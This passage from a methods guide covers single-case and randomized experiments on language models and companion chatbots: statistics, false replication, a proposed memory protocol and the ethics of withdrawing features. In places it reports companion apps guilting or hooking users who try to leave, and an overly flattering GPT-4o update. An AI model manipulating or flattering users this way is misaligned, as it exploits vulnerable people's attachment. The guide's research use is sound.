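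O'Brien, Limond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Brief Behavioural Activation for depression in adolescents with acquired brain injury*, dealt with a similar limit less convincingly. Each participant's therapy could start on any of seven days, so the smallest possible p-value for one person was 1/7, or .143, and they used that as the threshold for significance. Three of their nine tests on individual participants met it. If the therapy had no effect and the tests were independent, one or two would be expected to meet it, and the chance of three or more doing so would be about 13%.

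They also applied the lenient threshold to their group analysis, even though the group had 57,624 possible schedules. A wider choice of dates would have strengthened the individual tests. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* describes a trial of video therapy for five people with eating disorders, in which each person's treatment could begin on any of 22 days but no two people could start on the same day. This allowed over three million schedules, and a random sample of 1,000 of them gave a p-value of .002.

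### Measuring the size of the effect

A p-value does not show how much the behavior changed. For that, the researcher needs an effect size, and each kind leaves something out.

#### Overlap between phases

The nonoverlap of all pairs (NAP), introduced earlier as a check on baselines, can also compare a baseline with a treatment phase. The tutor's first baseline has six counts and its first reminder phase has five, which makes 30 pairs. The count with the reminder is lower in 29 of them and tied in one, so NAP is 29.5/30, or .98. For the second baseline and second reminder phase, the count with the reminder is lower in all 42 pairs, so NAP is 1.00.

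NAP can't exceed 1.00, so the second value would have been the same if the reminder had eliminated out-of-persona answers entirely. NAP also doesn't account for trends. In the earlier example, the tutor's formality was already falling steadily before the slang, but NAP is still 1.00 because all five later scores were lower than all five baseline scores.

Tau-U tries to correct for this. In one common version, the researcher counts how many pairs across the two phases moved in the expected direction, minus those that moved the other way. The researcher then subtracts the same count for pairs within the baseline, and divides by the number of pairs across the phases. In the formality example, all 25 pairs across the phases and all ten within the baseline moved downward, so

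Tau-U = (25 − 10) / 25 = .60.

This is lower than NAP but still suggests an effect. If the second phase had ten scores, all below the baseline, Tau-U would rise to (50 − 10)/50 = .80, so the same baseline trend lowers Tau-U less when the treatment phase is longer. If the baseline had trended in the opposite direction, Tau-U could be (25 + 10)/25 = 1.40, although a share of pairs should never exceed 1.

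Barnard-Brak and colleagues found that autocorrelation was moderately related to NAP but only minimally to Tau-U, and they advise against NAP when autocorrelation is high. Manolov, Moeyaert and Fingerhut note in *A Priori Justification for Effect Measures in Single-Case Experimental Designs* that the confidence intervals for both measures assume independent data. Both findings can hold for Tau-U, because an estimate can be stable while its confidence interval is wrong. Manolov and colleagues also point out that versions of Tau handle baseline trends differently, so researchers have to report which version they used.

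#### Percentage change

The log response ratio compares the averages directly:

LRR = ln(treatment average / baseline average).

For the tutor, the log response ratio is ln(3.09/6.46) = −0.74, a 52% drop in out-of-persona answers. Unlike NAP, which reaches its limit once the phases no longer overlap, the ratio continues to change with the size of the difference. But it makes sense only for a scale with a true zero, such as a count of slang terms. A judge model's formality score doesn't qualify, because a score of 0 doesn't mean that formality is absent.

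The percentage also depends on which answers the researcher counts. The same change was a 52% fall in out-of-persona answers and a 95% rise in answers in persona, from 3.54 to 6.91 per block. In the memory experiment, wrong answers rose by 108%, which sounds large but means only about one more wrong answer in ten. It is best to give the raw averages alongside any ratio.

#### Comparison with group studies

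Hanniffy and Kelly's effect sizes for individual workers ranged from 3.27 to 12.93. These are not comparable to effect sizes from group studies, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large, because they divided each worker's improvement by the scatter in that worker's own baseline. A group study divides by the scatter among people, which is usually much greater.

The between-case standardized mean difference, which the What Works Clearinghouse now uses, puts both kinds of variation in the denominator:

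d = average effect / √(variance within cases + variance between cases).

Suppose a reminder improves formality by 2 points, and the standard deviation is 1 within a conversation and 2 between conversations. Then d is 2/√(1² + 2²), or 0.89. Dividing by the standard deviation within a conversation alone would give 2.

Three conversations with copies of one model may barely differ from each other if they share a system prompt and simulated user. The denominator of d is then small, which makes d misleadingly large and not comparable with a d from a study of varied users.

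Manolov notes that in ABAB experiments, this measure leaves out the comparison between the first treatment phase and the second baseline. If the tutor's counts had stayed low after the reminder stopped, the calculation would not have included that failed reversal.

### Models for several cases

A multilevel model estimates the effect in each case and the average across cases at the same time. For the invoice agents, it could be

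yᵢₜ = β₀ᵢ + β₁ᵢt + β₂ᵢDᵢₜ + β₃ᵢDᵢₜ(t − sᵢ) + eᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is agent i's score in block t, and sᵢ is the block in which that agent gets the memory file. The indicator Dᵢₜ is 0 before block sᵢ and 1 from that block on. The first two terms describe the baseline's starting level and slope. The coefficient β₂ᵢ is the change in level when the file arrives, and β₃ᵢ is the change in slope afterward. The last term, eᵢₜ, is the remaining variation, which the researcher can allow to be autocorrelated. An agent that scores 2 throughout its baseline, jumps to 6 with the file and then rises by half a point per block has β₂ᵢ = 4 and β₃ᵢ = 0.5.

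The model treats each agent's β₂ᵢ as an average effect plus that agent's own deviation. If one agent's scores are very noisy, its estimate moves toward the average of the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. This helps when the agents are similar, but it can hide an agent whose effect really is different.

A Bayesian version adds prior distributions, which describe how plausible different values were before the experiment. It gives a probability for each possible effect instead of a p-value. Tang and colleagues describe a Bayesian analysis that combined all 23 patients from the amitriptyline trials. It gave a 94% probability of benefit for the patient whose p-value had risen from .04 to .15. The analysis did not account for autocorrelation, and Tang and colleagues suspect that doing so would have lowered the probability.

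*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes HiBayES, a framework that applies such models to AI evaluations. HiBayES uses distributions for counts, which would also suit most single-case data, since 93% of the outcomes in Shadish and Sullivan's survey were some form of count. A model that assumes a normal distribution could predict an impossible count, such as 11 out-of-persona answers from the tutor to ten questions.

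Manolov and colleagues report that three cases can be enough for these models to estimate the average effect without bias, but not to estimate how much the effect varies between cases. The average may also be uninformative. Manolov applied a two-level model to four everyday goals of a boy with a brain injury. The average immediate change was practically zero, but the standard deviation across goals was 0.70 on a scale from −3 to 2, so performance had improved on some goals and worsened on others.

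The usual multilevel model also leaves out the check that makes a multiple-baseline design convincing, which is whether the untreated agents stayed the same. It only compares each agent's baseline with its own treatment phase. Suppose an update to the language model at block 10 raised agent 3's scores four blocks before it got the file. The multilevel model would estimate a smaller effect for that agent, but its output would not show that the experiment had a problem, whereas a graph of the scores would show the early rise.

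### Should statistics decide?

Ledford and colleagues recommend against using effect sizes to judge causation, while the What Works Clearinghouse relies on them once a study passes its design checks. Hanniffy and Kelly take a middle position, in which visual analysis takes precedence and statistics supplement it. Levin and Kratochwill accept visual analysis, randomization tests and multilevel models as methods with different purposes, but reject conventional tests because they produce too many false positives.

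*Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* illustrates the randomization test with ABAB data from a woman with a brain injury, who alternated between standard occupational therapy and a new approach. Her average performance was 30% under standard therapy, 64% under the new approach, 54% after the return to standard therapy and 86% when the new approach resumed. None of the other 454 possible schedules gave a larger difference, so p is 1/455, or .002, provided that the schedule was chosen at random.

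But after rising by 34 points, her performance fell by only 9 when the new approach stopped. A visual analyst would doubt the reversal and wonder whether she was recovering anyway or had kept what she had learned. The test shows that the pattern fits this schedule unusually well, but it doesn't distinguish between those explanations.

The effect in the memory experiment is hard to see on the graph, but coin tosses set the schedule, and the p-value of .006 is good evidence that retrieval changed the answers. A judgment based on the graph alone would ignore the best evidence available. In the invoice experiment, a p-value of .17 is only weak evidence against the file's effect, because the design could not have produced a lower one.

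A reasonable rule for language models is to plan a randomization test whenever software controls the schedule and, when the effect is large enough to see on the graph, to make a causal claim only if both the test and the graph support it. If they disagree, the researcher should report the disagreement and look for its cause. For a small effect, the test should count for more than the graph, but only if the graph shows no failed reversal, model update or other problem with the design.

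The choice of analysis can also change the conclusion. When Manolov analyzed the boy's toothbrushing scores with several methods, NAP was .80, which Manolov classes as a moderate effect. The conservative dual-criterion method gave a p-value of .06, just missing the usual threshold. A third method, which projected the baseline trend with a band for its variability, showed no change. Manolov had named NAP as the main measure in advance. Without that commitment, a researcher could have published whichever result they preferred.

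### False replication and other errors with models

It costs very little to get another reply from a model, which makes some old statistical mistakes much easier to commit.

#### Counting replies as cases

False replication means treating repeated measurements of one case as if they were separate cases. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who analyzes 1,000 replies from one model to one prompt as if they came from 1,000 participants. The confidence interval becomes very narrow, but it describes only how that model responds to that prompt.

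*GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, uses a formula from survey research to measure the loss of information:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of replies in each group and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same group. In the earlier example of two kinds of noise, the variance was 4 among replies at one moment and 1 over time, so ρ is 1/5. With 20 replies in each of 24 blocks, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8, and the 480 replies are worth 100 independent ones. However many more the researcher samples, they will never be worth more than 24/0.2 = 120. Autocorrelation between blocks would lower that limit further.

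*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates that treating individual rows of data as independent in one of its experiments would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. The paper therefore averages the replies to each prompt and compares those averages. It discloses one exception, an analysis of 195 individual rows from 75 prompts.

A randomization test protects against this mistake if the researcher relabels whole blocks. Shuffling individual replies instead would create millions of arrangements that the software could never have drawn. Sampling 1,000 replies per block would make each count more precise, but the tutor experiment would still have only 35 possible schedules, so its smallest possible p-value would still be 1/35.

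Suppose a researcher runs the ABAB experiment on five forks of one conversation and finds the effect in all five. This shows that the result is repeatable from that starting point, but all five forks share whatever was unusual about the conversation. To claim that reminders work in this model's conversations generally, the researcher needs conversations with different users and topics. A claim about language models in general requires testing several models, and *GYROval* warns that ordinary tests give too many false positives even with 11 to 20 models.

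#### Trying many probes

Reporting only the best of the tutor's ten probes misleads for the same reason as reporting only the best of many conversations. If the reminder does nothing, the real schedule has a 1 in 35 chance of giving the largest difference on each probe. With ten independent probes, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − (34/35)¹⁰, or 25%. Probes in the same conversation usually resemble each other, which lowers that chance.

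The number of choices grows quickly when the researcher also varies the temperature, judge model and wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which results count as one family of tests and disclosing every prompt variant, including those abandoned during development. The simplest solution is to combine the ten probes into one score, as in the tutor experiment.

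If the researcher is interested in individual probes, the randomization test can correct for searching across all ten. For each possible schedule, the researcher calculates all ten differences, divides each by that probe's overall standard deviation and keeps the largest result. The p-value is the share of schedules whose largest value is at least as high as the one from the schedule actually used.

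#### Stopping when the graph looks good

Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result can also produce a false effect. Suppose retrieval does nothing, and a researcher compares pairs of sessions, one with retrieval and one without, and counts how often the session with retrieval is worse. Assume there are no ties. In a single test after 12 pairs, p falls below .05 only if the session with retrieval is worse in at least ten, which happens by chance 1.9% of the time. If the researcher instead tests after every pair from the fifth onward and stops as soon as p is below .05, the chance of a false alarm by the twelfth pair is 6.3%, and it keeps rising if the experiment continues.

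Stopping early also invalidates the list of schedules in an ABAB experiment. The count of 35 schedules depends on the tutor experiment having a fixed length of 24 blocks. If the researcher would have stopped at block 22 or continued to block 30 depending on the graph, 35 is no longer the right number to divide by.

Fixing the number of blocks in advance avoids both problems. If replies are expensive, the researcher can instead save money by collecting fewer of them within each block. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that stops sampling an item once the estimate reaches a chosen precision. In a single-case experiment, the researcher could use such a rule to decide how many replies to collect at each point, with the same target precision in every phase. The random schedule alone would determine when the condition changes and when the experiment ends.

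## Companion chatbots: experiments in which a person is part of the case

A researcher can restore a tutor or an invoice agent from a saved copy, so that nothing from the last phase remains. This doesn't work with a companion chatbot, which an app such as Replika offers as a friend, partner or confidant. If the researcher switches off the companion's memory, the user still remembers last week's conversations. The user may also notice the change and start writing shorter or angrier messages, which then affect the companion's replies. The case therefore has to be the user and the chatbot together.

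### How the two influence each other

Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured both sides of a conversation. They recruited 266 US adults and gave each one a controversial topic from a list of 50. One group read a fixed statement that opposed their own view. The other two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against them. For one of these groups, the system prompt also included personal details, such as the participant's age, occupation and reasons for their opinion. The researchers then compared the final opinions with the starting ones on a five-point scale:

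| Group | Average change in the person's rating | Average change in the chatbot's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The chatbot's position changed more than the people's did. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so small random shifts raise them instead of canceling out. That is probably why people who had only read a statement still "changed" by 0.75. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from them. The chatbot had been prompted to defend its starting position, so its movement is closer to persona drift than to a change of opinion.

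Jiang and colleagues present weak evidence for their conclusion that personalization amplified the shifts on both sides. The two chatbots differed by 0.29 points, with a standard error of about 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The averages also don't show which side moved. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended up closer mainly because the chatbot moved, but in 36 it was mainly the person. In 25 they didn't get closer at all. A researcher who studies one pair therefore can't assume that the chatbot will be the one to adapt. Either side was most likely to change after participants told personal stories, which make up much of what people share with companion chatbots.

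### Separating the model's part

Suppose a companion chatbot gets a memory feature and becomes more agreeable, while its user starts asking for approval more often. Either change could be reinforcing the other. To find out what the model contributes, the researcher has to hold the user's side of the conversation constant.

One method is to replay the same user messages to different versions of the chatbot. Keeman and Keeman (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, after users complained that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy. They wrote the user's messages for 14 emotionally difficult conversations of ten turns and ran each conversation five times with each of three models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A judge model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

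Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, with no significant difference. But between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, recognition of crises improved from 8.41 to 9.20, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Keeman and Keeman think users mistook these changes for a loss of empathy.

The results are decent evidence that the newer models didn't become generally less empathetic in new conversations. They are weaker evidence of what long-term users lost, because the scripted conversations had no months of shared history and the scripted user couldn't react to a reply that felt cold. The empathy scores were also so close to the top of the scale that small differences would have been hard to detect.

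Replaying a real user's messages to a forked copy of the companion has a similar problem. If the original companion praised a plan and the user wrote "Thanks, I'll do it tomorrow", that message makes little sense after the copy has criticized the plan. The further the copy's replies depart from the original ones, the less the conversation resembles one the user would have had.

A simulated user can respond to what the companion writes. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o chat with six companion apps for four exchanges and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the apps used guilt, a teasing hook or another tactic to keep the user talking. This method works well for testing how apps respond to farewells, but it can't show what the replies do to a lonely person who has used the app for a year, because the simulated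 user has no life outside the chat for them to affect. To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues ran separate experiments with 3,300 adults, in which the tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

| Method | What it can isolate | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the user's messages to a fork | The model's response to the same words | The user's reactions to the new replies |
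| Simulated user | The model's behavior in a conversation that can change course | The real user's history, feelings and life outside the chat |
| Live user and companion | The effect on the pair | A clean division between the two |

### What group trials have found

The largest of the trials so far comes from OpenAI and MIT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or a free choice).

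After accounting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used the engaging voice ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on it than people who used text. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose freely. Across all nine groups, loneliness and contact with other people both fell a little. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

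An average like this can differ from nearly every participant's own result. The estimated fall in loneliness was 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4. If that figure is in scale points, one person in 50 could have improved by a full point while nobody else changed. Chatbot use also varied widely, from 1 to 28 minutes a day, with an average of about 5. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent at the end, but they had chosen how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat more rather than the other way around.

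Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report that over a 28-day study, people's preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans toward AI only if they had been talking to the chatbot about personal topics. This was the same trial with the same 981 people, so it isn't a replication of the first report.

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a person, and the researchers then assigned them one or the other at random. Participants rated the AI above the human listener on empathy and enjoyment only if they had wanted the AI. A judge model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not participants had wanted the AI. A user's rating of a companion can therefore change without any change in the companion's behavior.

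*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without a chatbot. Its 183 participants either chatted with Replika or played word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. On average, Replika had no significant effect on social health or relationships. But people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives.

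The measure of impact behind the second finding ignored direction, so someone who thought Replika had badly damaged their friendships got the same score as someone who thought it had greatly improved them. The finding therefore doesn't show harm. The researchers also didn't control how humanlike each person found the chatbot, so another trait could explain both answers.

Only one of these trials is about memory. For *MEM-STRESS* (November 2026), Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues gave 60 adults a stress-management chatbot for four weeks, with 13 sessions each. Both versions of the chatbot received a summary of past conversations, and one also received sleep, heart rate and activity data from a ring the user wore. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding the ring data, and can't show the effect of switching memory on or off.

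Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the group with ring data and 3.6% in the other group, but the difference was not significant. The researchers hadn't assigned people at random, and the group with ring data started out somewhat more stressed, so it had more room to improve. The other group's chatbot had a summary of past chats but mentioned an earlier event in only 0.5% of sessions. A memory feature can be on and hardly show in the chatbot's replies, so researchers planning memory experiments have to check what it adds to the context.

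All these trials compared different people, and none switched a condition on or off for the same person. In *MEM-STRESS*, participants rated their mood before and after each session, which would have been enough points for a single-case graph if the researchers had changed the chatbot partway through.

### Does memory make this companion more agreeable to this user?

The following protocol is a proposal. A research team runs its own companion on a fixed model version and recruits four adults who have never used it. Each user starts one new chat a day for 35 days. The system saves notes for each user from day 1, but the companion doesn't receive them until that user's start date. Software randomly draws four different start dates from days 8 to 28, so each user has at least seven days without memory and eight with it.

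#### Consent

The team tells users that the companion will start to remember them at some point, but not when. It also explains what the notes may contain, who will read the chats, and how to delete a note or leave the study. Users also need to know what will happen on day 36. If the companion disappears then, the study ends with the kind of loss it was designed to avoid. The team could let users keep the companion for a few months or take a copy of their notes.

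#### Measuring both parties

"Agreeable" here means the companion accepts a doubtful claim without questioning it. Before day 1, the researcher interviews each user about their worries and plans, then writes a pool of probes in the user's style. One might be "My sister hasn't texted back since Sunday, so she must be angry with me. Right?"

Each evening, the software puts ten of these probes to forks of that day's chat, once with the saved notes and once without. It then discards the forks and saves nothing from them to memory. A judge model counts the claims the companion accepted, which gives a score from 0 to 10. The team should add a few probes in which the user is clearly right, because a companion that disputes everything would otherwise look ideal.

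Every day before the chat, users should rate their loneliness and distress and report how much time they spent with other people. In *MEM-STRESS*, participants filled in the later stress questionnaires after a conversation, and Shimgekar and colleagues think this may have lowered the scores in both groups. The software also counts how often each user asks the companion for approval.

#### Masking

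Complete masking is impossible because the user will probably notice when the companion asks about their sister by name. At the end, the researcher can ask users to guess the date the change began, which shows how obvious it was. The judge model is easier to mask, since software can remove names and references to earlier chats from the replies before scoring.

Because users can't be masked, their opinion of how agreeable the companion is should not be the main outcome. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, people rated the standard and personalized chatbots almost equally for excessive agreement (4.6 and 4.4 out of 9), although the personalized one changed its position more on average.

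#### Missing days

People will skip some days. The researcher should leave those days blank, keep the start date as drawn, and report how many days each user missed with and without memory. If a user skips one day in the first two weeks and six in the two weeks after memory starts, the memory may have caused the increase. The plan should also set a minimum, such as five completed days in each phase, and the researcher should draw no conclusion about a user who falls below it.

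#### Analysis and verdict

The main comparison is between the companion's score without notes before the start date and its score with notes afterward, since those are the conditions the user actually experienced. For each user, the randomization test ranks the real start date among the 21 possible ones. These results are invented:

| User | Memory starts | Average score before | Average score after | Rank of the real date | p |
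|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 11 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1st | .048 |
| 2 | Day 15 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1st | .048 |
| 3 | Day 20 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 12th | .57 |
| 4 | Day 26 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 2nd | .095 |

The answer is yes for user 1, provided the graph shows a clear rise on day 11 and the other three companions didn't change that day. The same goes for user 2. If memory had no effect on anyone, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of the four real dates ranked first, but only about a 1% chance that two or more did.

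There is no sign of an effect for user 3, and the evidence for user 4 is inconclusive. The average rise across all four users is 1.75, which describes user 3 poorly. The researcher might look at user 3's notes next, since they may include a request to be blunt or contain nothing relevant to the probes.

The forks help explain the rise for user 1:

| | Fork without notes | Fork with notes |
|---|---|---|
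| Before memory started | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| After memory started | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Before day 11, the notes raised the score on the forks by 1.5. The user had never talked to a companion with memory at that point, so this half of the total rise of 3.0 can't depend on the user's reaction to the feature. The other half appeared only after the feature went live. The score without notes rose by 1.0, so something in the daily chats had changed, and the effect of the notes grew by 0.5, perhaps because there were more of them.

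The change in the daily chats could come from the user's messages or from the companion's replies earlier that day, which it had produced with the notes. To find out which, the researcher can replay the user's messages to a copy that never receives notes. If that copy scores about 4, the user's messages are probably the cause. If it scores about 3, the companion's earlier replies are more likely.

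Timing also helps show what caused a change. Suppose user 1's requests for approval rise from two a day to five, but only in the second week with memory. The extra requests can't have caused a rise in the companion's score that began earlier, on day 11, though they could have kept the score high.

### The ethics of taking something away

A reversal design would test more strongly whether the effect depends on memory, but the researcher would have to remove the companion's memory of the user. Users can take such changes very hard. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o, cites research on Replika users who were "distraught" after the company scaled back the chatbot's romantic features. Some saw the change as their companion's death.

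Reactions also vary too much for a group average to guide the treatment of one person. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users described the loss as a technical deletion and others as the death of a person (Banks, cited in Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

This is the main reason to prefer a staggered introduction, in which nobody loses a feature they have come to rely on. Adding memory also carries a risk, because it may make a user more attached to the companion. Preferences can shift quickly. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70% of people who had talked to an AI for five minutes chose an AI for their next emotional conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

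If a question requires withdrawal, the researcher can start with forks or simulated users and involve real users only if those can't answer it. With real users, the withdrawal should be short, they should agree to it in advance, and the researcher should keep a saved copy to restore everything the same day. Withdrawing a persona is riskier than withdrawing a set of notes, because the user may feel that a stranger has taken the companion's place.

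The team has to write the stopping rules into the plan before the first chat. For example, they could stop the experiment if a user's distress is at least three points above their own baseline average for two days in a row, if the user mentions self-harm, if the companion encourages something dangerous, or if the user asks to stop. The user should then decide whether the companion's memory stays on, since switching it off automatically could make things worse.

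The team can't rely on the companion to notice a crisis. Keeman and Keeman report that in a scripted conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognizing the danger in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. A trained person should review flagged messages every day and be able to contact the user. The button for leaving the study should be outside the chat, because some companion apps press users to stay when they say goodbye.

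The purpose of such an experiment largely determines whether it needs formal approval. Stunnenberg, Deinum and colleagues (2020) developed a flowchart in *N-of-1 Trials* for deciding whether a trial on one patient is ordinary care or research that an ethics board must review. *N-of-1 Trials: When is ethics approval needed?*, a post by an international network of researchers in the field, explains that a trial meant only to find the best treatment for one patient may not need formal review, while one meant to produce general knowledge typically does.

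The protocol above is clearly research. When a person switches their own companion's memory on and off to choose a setting, the trial is closer to the first kind, but no clinician supervises it. The network's post adds that consent, privacy and limits on risk still matter when no board has to approve the trial.

### Product changes as natural experiments

Companies often change their companion chatbots without involving researchers. Such a change is called a natural experiment if it happens to create a useful comparison, but most product changes create poor comparisons.

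When Replika removed its erotic role-play features in 2023, the reactions showed how much some users cared. But the removal was only an AB design, so news coverage or another update could also have caused any later change in loneliness or use. If a million users all lose the features on the same day, the before and after averages are very precise, but there is still no comparison to show what would have happened without the removal.

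OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when GPT-5 came out, restored it after users protested, and retired it on February 13, 2026. Users had the model, lost it, got it back and lost it again, which is the order of a reversal design. But OpenAI restored the model because of how users reacted to its removal, so the outcome determined when the condition changed.

From September 2025, the restored service could switch a user who had selected GPT-4o to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. A user who found GPT-4o colder that autumn may have been talking to a different model. Earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had released and then withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Anyone comparing a user's chats from spring and autumn would have to account for all of these changes.

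Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts are a good source on what protesting users valued and could suggest outcomes to measure in an experiment. Like other collections of complaints, they can't show how many users shared these views or whether the model's replies had changed.

Replaying old chats could help with that last question, but only if the old model is still available. Wu reports that OpenAI never released a dated version of the later GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT, and removed the undated one from its API on February 17, 2026. The newest dated version is from November 2024. A researcher who finds no difference between that version and a newer model may not have tested the version that users missed.

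A staggered rollout would be much more informative. Suppose a company is adding a memory feature to its companion and randomly divides its users into four groups, which get the feature in weeks 3, 5, 7 and 9. As with the invoice agents, comparing these users with the groups still waiting would help the company tell whether something other than the feature had caused a change. The company would also have several weeks of earlier data for every user, so it could look for people whose results differ sharply from the average and invite some of them to join a closer experiment.

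Letting users choose when to turn on the memory feature could spoil the comparison, because the most eager users will turn it on first. The company therefore has to compare the groups by the date it offered the feature, not the date each person accepted it. Users could also spoil the comparison if they read about the feature online and change how they talk to the companion before they get it.

The same approach could make a retirement less abrupt. A company withdrawing a model could let some users, chosen by lottery, keep it for one or two extra months. Nobody would lose the model earlier than planned, and the users who kept it would provide the comparison that was missing in February 2026. The company would still need consent before asking people about loneliness or reading their chats, and would have to tell the winners exactly when their extra time ends.
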